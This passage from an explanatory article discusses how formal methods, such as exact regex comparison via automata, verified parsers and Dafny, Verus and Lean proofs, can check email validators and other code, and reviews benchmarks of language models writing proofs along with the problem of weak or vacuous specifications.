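Unjustified objections do more harm if an agent acts on them automatically, because it may break correct code, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when revising its own drafts in Haeri and Ghelichi's study. A second model may not share all of the first one's assumptions, but it still has no access to the unstated rules.

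AI review can find errors that people have missed. During the preparation of FrontierCode 2.0, an agent found a security vulnerability in a solution that a project had accepted. People at Cognition confirmed it and reported it to the project's maintainers. This single success doesn't show how often such an agent raises false alarms.

Whether a reviewer's objection to an email validator is justified can depend on the validator's purpose. Objecting that a pattern accepts `admin@mailserver1` is a false alarm under RFC 5321 but a useful warning for a public sign-up form. The reviewer can tell the difference only if the request includes that purpose.

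## What formal checks can prove

A formal check proves something about all of a program's possible inputs, including edge cases nobody has thought of, while tests and reviewers can examine only some of them. Software can do this automatically for classical regular expressions. For most other code, somebody has to write a proof, and language models became much better at writing proofs during 2026. In both cases, the check compares the code with a set of rules that can themselves be wrong.

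### Comparing two patterns on every string

Under RFC 5321, an unquoted local part can't start or end with a dot or contain two dots in a row. Two characters are enough to study this rule. Let `a` stand for every permitted character except the dot, and keep the dot as it is. The loose pattern `[a.]+`, like the first part of Pattern A, allows dots anywhere. The strict pattern `a+(\.a+)*` follows the rule by matching runs of `a` with single dots between them. Both patterns accept `a` and `a.a`, so testing only those two strings won't reveal a difference between them.

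An exact comparison begins by turning each pattern into a finite automaton. Shelat and colleagues define an automaton as a set of states, a start state, some accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and character. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last character.

The loose pattern needs two states, "empty" and "non-empty", and accepts in "non-empty". The strict pattern needs three states and accepts only in "complete". It starts in "needs a letter", moves to "complete" after a letter, and returns to "needs a letter" after a dot. A dot read in "needs a letter" sends it to "broken", which it can never leave.

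The comparison program runs both automata in step on the same characters and records every pair of states they can reach:

| Loose pattern's state | Strict pattern's state | Shortest string leading there | Loose accepts | Strict accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | needs a letter | (no characters) | no | no |
| non-empty | complete | `a` | yes | yes |
| non-empty | broken | `.` | yes | no |
| non-empty | needs a letter | `a.` | yes | no |

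Any further character leads back to one of these four pairs, so the search is complete. The shortest string on which the patterns disagree is a single dot. The strict pattern never accepts in a pair where the loose one rejects, which proves that switching from the loose pattern to the strict one can't cause any new acceptances.

A finite search can cover infinitely many strings because two automata with m and n states have at most m × n pairs of states. The shortest path to any pair never repeats a pair, so if two patterns differ, they differ on some string shorter than m × n characters. Here the limit is 6, so testing all 63 strings of up to five characters would also be a proof. Without knowing how many states a program has, a tester can't tell when to stop.

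One counterexample may not reveal every mistake. A developer who sees `.` might only forbid a dot at the start, with `a[a.]*`. The next comparison then returns `a.`. If the developer also forbids a dot at the end, with `a([a.]*a)?`, a third comparison returns `a..a`.

It is also possible to count the difference. Every string that the strict pattern accepts ends in `a`. If it has n characters and n is at least 3, it is a shorter accepted string followed by either `a` or `.a`, so the number of accepted strings is

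f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2), with f(1) = f(2) = 1

These are the Fibonacci numbers, and f(10) = 55. The loose pattern accepts all 2^10 = 1,024 strings of length 10, so 969 of them break the rule.

The same search can prove that two patterns accept the same strings. The repair to Pattern B, the regex that could stall a server, made the separator in `\w+([\.-]?\w+)*` mandatory. With `a` for word characters and a dot for separators, the old and new versions both produce the three-state automaton above, so the search finds no difference between them. The proof doesn't cover running time, which is exponential on some inputs for the old version but not for the new one.

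The shortest ordinary RFC 5321 address that Pattern A wrongly rejects is `a@a`. The shortest strings it wrongly accepts, such as `.@a.aa`, have six characters, so a program that stops at the first and shortest difference won't report them. A developer should search for false rejections and false acceptances separately, after adding any extra rule the site wants, such as requiring a dot in the domain.

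### Costs and limits

The comparison needs deterministic automata, which have exactly one next state for each character. Çakar and colleagues point out that these can take exponentially more space than nondeterministic automata, which may have several. For example, a deterministic automaton that matches strings whose third letter from the end is an "a" must track whether each of the last three letters was an "a", which takes 2^3 = 8 states. For the thirtieth letter from the end, it needs more than a billion. Some comparisons of short patterns are therefore impractical. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

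Email rules are much easier. No finite automaton can handle nested comments, but otherwise it mainly has to count up to 64 characters in the local part, 63 in a label and 254 in the whole address. For ordinary ASCII addresses, that takes at most a few tens of thousands of states.

Patterns with look-ahead can still be compared, but the comparison is larger. At the start of a pattern, `(?=.{1,254}$)` requires the string to match a second pattern as well, so the program can run one more automaton alongside the others. Backreferences are a more serious obstacle. The pattern `^(.+)@\1$` accepts any text that is repeated after the @ sign, such as `bob@bob`, but an automaton with a fixed number of states can't store text of unlimited length. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all patterns with backreferences.

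The comparison must also use the same rules as the engine that will run the pattern. If it treats `$` as the very end of the text, it will miss Python's acceptance of a final newline. If it treats `\w` as ASCII, it will be wrong about accented letters in Python 3. Patterns that describe the same language can still extract different text. `a|ab` and `ab|a` are equivalent in this sense, but when a backtracking engine searches "ab", the first extracts "a" and the second extracts "ab". If the surrounding code trims spaces before calling the regex, the validator accepts strings that the pattern rejects.

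Three free tools can do this kind of comparison, none of which supports backreferences:

- *greenery*, a Python library, handles classical patterns. It can subtract one pattern from another and list the strings that remain, which are the differences in one direction.
- *dk.brics.automaton*, a Java library, also supports intersection, complement and numeric ranges such as `<0-255>`, which is handy for address literals. In its default syntax an unescaped @ means "any string", so a developer who pastes in an email pattern gets a meaningless comparison.
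- *Z3*, a general solver for logical formulas, can combine regexes with conditions on length. The user has to build the pattern from function calls, and the solver sometimes gives no answer.

If a tool reports a string on which two patterns differ, a developer can confirm it by running both patterns on that string in the real engine. A report of no difference can't be checked so simply, so the developer has to rely on the tool being correct. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), coding agents tried to write Lean versions of 43 software projects, including the regex library greenery, and prove that they met their specifications. All four agent configurations proved the same five of greenery's 26 specifications. This suggests that software for manipulating regexes is hard to verify, though it isn't evidence of a bug in greenery.

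### Parsers with proofs

A *parser* is a program that works out the structure of its input. Instead of writing one by hand, a developer can write a description of the format and have a verified generator produce the code. EverParse does this for binary message formats. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) applies its guarantee to a generated function V:

V(b, ℓ) = true if and only if b has at least ℓ bytes and its fields satisfy C

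Here b is the input, ℓ is a length, and C is the list of constraints in the description. "If and only if" means that the parser makes no false acceptances or false rejections relative to C. The proof also guarantees that the parser always finishes.

A formally verified program can still have bugs in its parser if the proof doesn't cover it. *Intrinsic Verification of Parsers and Formal Grammar Theory in Dependent Lambek Calculus* (2025) reports that the only bugs found in an early version of CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, were in its parser, which had no proof at the time. CompCert later got a verified parser.

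Email addresses are text, so they need a different kind of generator. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) cites verified parsers for several classes of grammar. One uses Earley's method, which works for every context-free grammar and so could handle nested comments. *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (2024) lists others, including a verified compiler for part of Protocol Buffers, a common format for exchanging data between programs.

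The formal grammar in RFC 5321 doesn't contain all the rules. The range 0 to 255 for each number in an IPv4 address literal appears only in a comment, and the length limits appear in prose elsewhere in the document. A parser proven to match the grammar could still accept `user@[300.0.0.1]` or a local part of 65 letters.

Models might help collect such rules. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (2025) uses GPT-4o to extract message formats from RFCs and Z3 to check existing parsers against them. Preparing the reference formats used to judge the extraction took from half an hour for IPv4, which has 14 fields, to six hours for BGP-4, whose RFC has 104 pages. These are binary formats with numbered fields, so success with them wouldn't guarantee success with email.

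*VUPER* (2026) verifies a parser for ASN.1, a notation for data formats, without a separate description of the format. It compares the parser with the matching *serializer*, which turns data back into bytes. Roughly, parsing the serializer's output must return the original data. The paper argues that its extended version of this check gives a guarantee equivalent to a proof against a formal description. The parser and serializer can still agree if both are based on the same misreading of the standard.

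### Proving a program against its specification

Dafny, Verus and Lean extend the idea to programs in general. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus verifies programs in Rust, and Lean is a language for mathematical proofs in which people can also write programs. A specification typically has *preconditions*, which the input must satisfy, and *postconditions*, which the result must satisfy. Here is the `clamp` function in Dafny:

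```
method Clamp(x: int, lo: int, hi: int) returns (r: int)
  requires lo <= hi
  ensures x < lo ==> r == lo
  ensures x > hi ==> r == hi
  ensures lo <= x <= hi ==> r == x
{
  if x < lo { r := lo; }
  else if x > hi { r := hi; }
  else { r := x; }
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are rules R1 to R3. Dafny translates them and the code into logical formulas, and a solver shows that the rules hold for all integers. The precondition `lo <= hi` replaces R4, which requires an error when the limits are swapped. Dafny rejects any call from other verified code that might violate this precondition. It does not check calls from ordinary programs to the compiled function, and the proof does not cover what happens if one of them swaps the limits.

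Loops are harder to check, because no solver can try every possible number of repetitions. The usual method is to find a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. Its loop repeatedly moves the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res`. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The invariant is that continuing the reversal from the current pair would produce the right answer. When `cur` reaches 0, there is nothing left to move, so `res` must be that answer. The proof also covers the edge case of a reversed number too large for 32 bits, for which the function must return 0.

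### How well models write proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them, usually allowing five attempts. Success depended strongly on the language. At least one model solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

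*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) measured writing code, specifications and proofs separately on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. When given both the specification and the code, it wrote an acceptable Verus proof for 13.8%. When given the plain description, it produced all three for 6.8%.

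Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write proofs in Lean and revise them using the checker's error messages. It proved all 1,325 statements about the 1,007 problems then in VeriContest, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. Feedback explains part of the improvement over earlier results. When they ran Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The Verus reference proofs were public and may have been in its training data, but no Lean versions existed. The researchers verify code for customers, so they benefit from the publicity, but Lean's small core program checked every Lean proof.

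Other work also suggests that feedback helps. *Eureka* (2026) reports that on VERINA, a set of 189 small Lean tasks, general-purpose models proved at most 19.6% even with 128 separate attempts, while agents that revised their proofs using Lean's feedback all proved at least 84.7%. Open-weight models, including large ones, can still do poorly. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), five of seven such models, including gpt-oss-120B, produced no verified Dafny programs for 11 problems when given only plain descriptions, while Gemma 4-31B solved six.

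Larger and more realistic code remains difficult to verify. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system of cooperating agents proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about Rust programs, with 30 minutes for each. The success rate was highest for edge-case statements, at 84.1%, and was 31.0% for explicit contracts. Edge cases are hard to think of, but statements about them seem comparatively easy to prove once somebody has written them down. This may be because many edge cases concern one particular kind of input, such as an empty list, and so need shorter proofs than a full description of the result.

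In *Vero*, the best configuration, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The completed projects included Python's IP address library (68 specifications) and the parser library vest (42). On a program that checks security certificates, no configuration could prove four rules about matching domain names, including wildcard names. These string rules resemble the ones in an email validator. The models tested were older than Opus 5.5.

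### A correct proof of the wrong rules

The main objection to all this is that a proof shows only that a program agrees with its formal specification. Suppose somebody replaces the three postconditions of `Clamp` with one:

```
ensures lo <= r <= hi
```

The program `r := lo` always returns the lower limit, yet it satisfies a specification that requires only that `r` lie between `lo` and `hi`. Dafny will accept the program with a valid proof, even though the specification sounds like a fair description of forcing a number into a range.

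In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating Python through Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. Only 1,270 programs passed the stricter HumanEval+ tests, so at least 355 of the programs Dafny accepted gave a wrong result. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined rule, though this measure misses good postconditions that state their rule directly.

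One verification system requires every proof to refer to a written rule. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in translation or in the tests could also explain some failures.

Human reviewers also miss errors. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. According to figures collected by Ganguly and colleagues, the company Harmonic proved 160 of the 189 statements on VERINA and disproved 23 more. In those 23 tasks, the supplied program and its specification contradicted each other, so at least one of them was wrong.

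An attempted proof can expose a contradiction in a specification, but a specification that is too weak only makes the proof easier. *Vero* describes an audit procedure in which an agent can submit a formal proof that no program could satisfy a specification. The procedure found errors that had survived manual review, but it can't detect a missing rule, because leaving out a rule never makes a specification impossible to satisfy.

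### Testing the specification

One response is to test the specification on examples, as one would a program. Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe that turns postconditions into runnable checks, then tested the checks on correct results they should accept and wrong results they should reject. They produced the wrong results by planting errors in correct programs and by altering correct outputs, with a median of 2,610 wrong results per problem.

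This process exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification lacked the requirement that each position be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. Post2Exe could convert only 85% of the postconditions, and people had to review the others. *SpecSyn* (2026) similarly improves model-written specifications by checking whether they distinguish the original program from altered versions.

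In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases from plain-language requirements for specifications in Alloy, a language for describing how data fit together, and found it quite effective. Positive test cases, which the specification should allow, can reveal rules that are too strict, and negative ones, which it should forbid, can reveal rules that are too loose.

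One of their requirements is "Only students can be enrolled in courses". GPT-5's negative example, an enrolled professor who is not a student, exposes a wrong specification that says every student must be enrolled in something, because that specification allows it. Another wrong specification says that no professor may be enrolled. It passes both the positive and the negative example, although in this model a person can be both a professor and a student. An example with an enrolled person who is both would have exposed this mistake, which was the most common one their own students made.

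Testing a specification still requires someone to think of the right example. It is worthwhile because a specification is often shorter than the code, and once the specification is right, a proof can show that the code meets it for every input. But like mutation testing of ordinary test suites, planting errors in a program to test its specification won't reveal a rule that both the program and the specification lack.

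A trusted program can also replace a written specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) starts from a slow reference function f, has agents write a faster version f′, and requires a proof that f = f′ on all valid inputs. Nobody has to write postconditions, but f′ inherits any bugs in f, and the proof doesn't cover inputs outside the precondition.

Every translation from one formal language to another also needs checking. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate all 1,007 specifications before proving anything. Test suites confirmed 658 of them. By their own breakdown, they reviewed only a sample of 40 from another 178, so neither a test suite nor a reviewer individually checked the remaining 138. They found no errors in the ones they checked. In 17 problems they also replaced characters with bytes, which was safe because the preconditions allowed only ASCII.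 In an email validator that accepts `grå@grå.org`, the same replacement would have changed the length of the input.

### When a tested library is the better choice

For an ordinary sign-up form, a maintained library parser with a public test suite is usually a better choice than a new proof. The hard part of validating email is deciding which rules to apply, and a proof can't settle that. A widely used library has also had years of complaints from people whose addresses it refused. Proofs have become easier to produce, but specifications still take skilled work. For *Vero*, people spent between several hours and a few days on each project, mostly reviewing translations and specifications.

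Libraries follow different standards. A parser for message headers, for example, may accept comments in an address. The developer should find out which standard a library implements and test the library on addresses with apostrophes, plus signs and long top-level domains.

A verified parser is worth the effort when many programs depend on it, or when attackers can send it malformed data and a mistake would let them into the system. Exact regex comparison is useful far more often because it takes so little work. If a developer asks a model to add the apostrophe to Pattern A, the developer can use one comparison to prove that the new pattern still accepts everything the old one did, and that every newly accepted address has an apostrophe before the @ sign.
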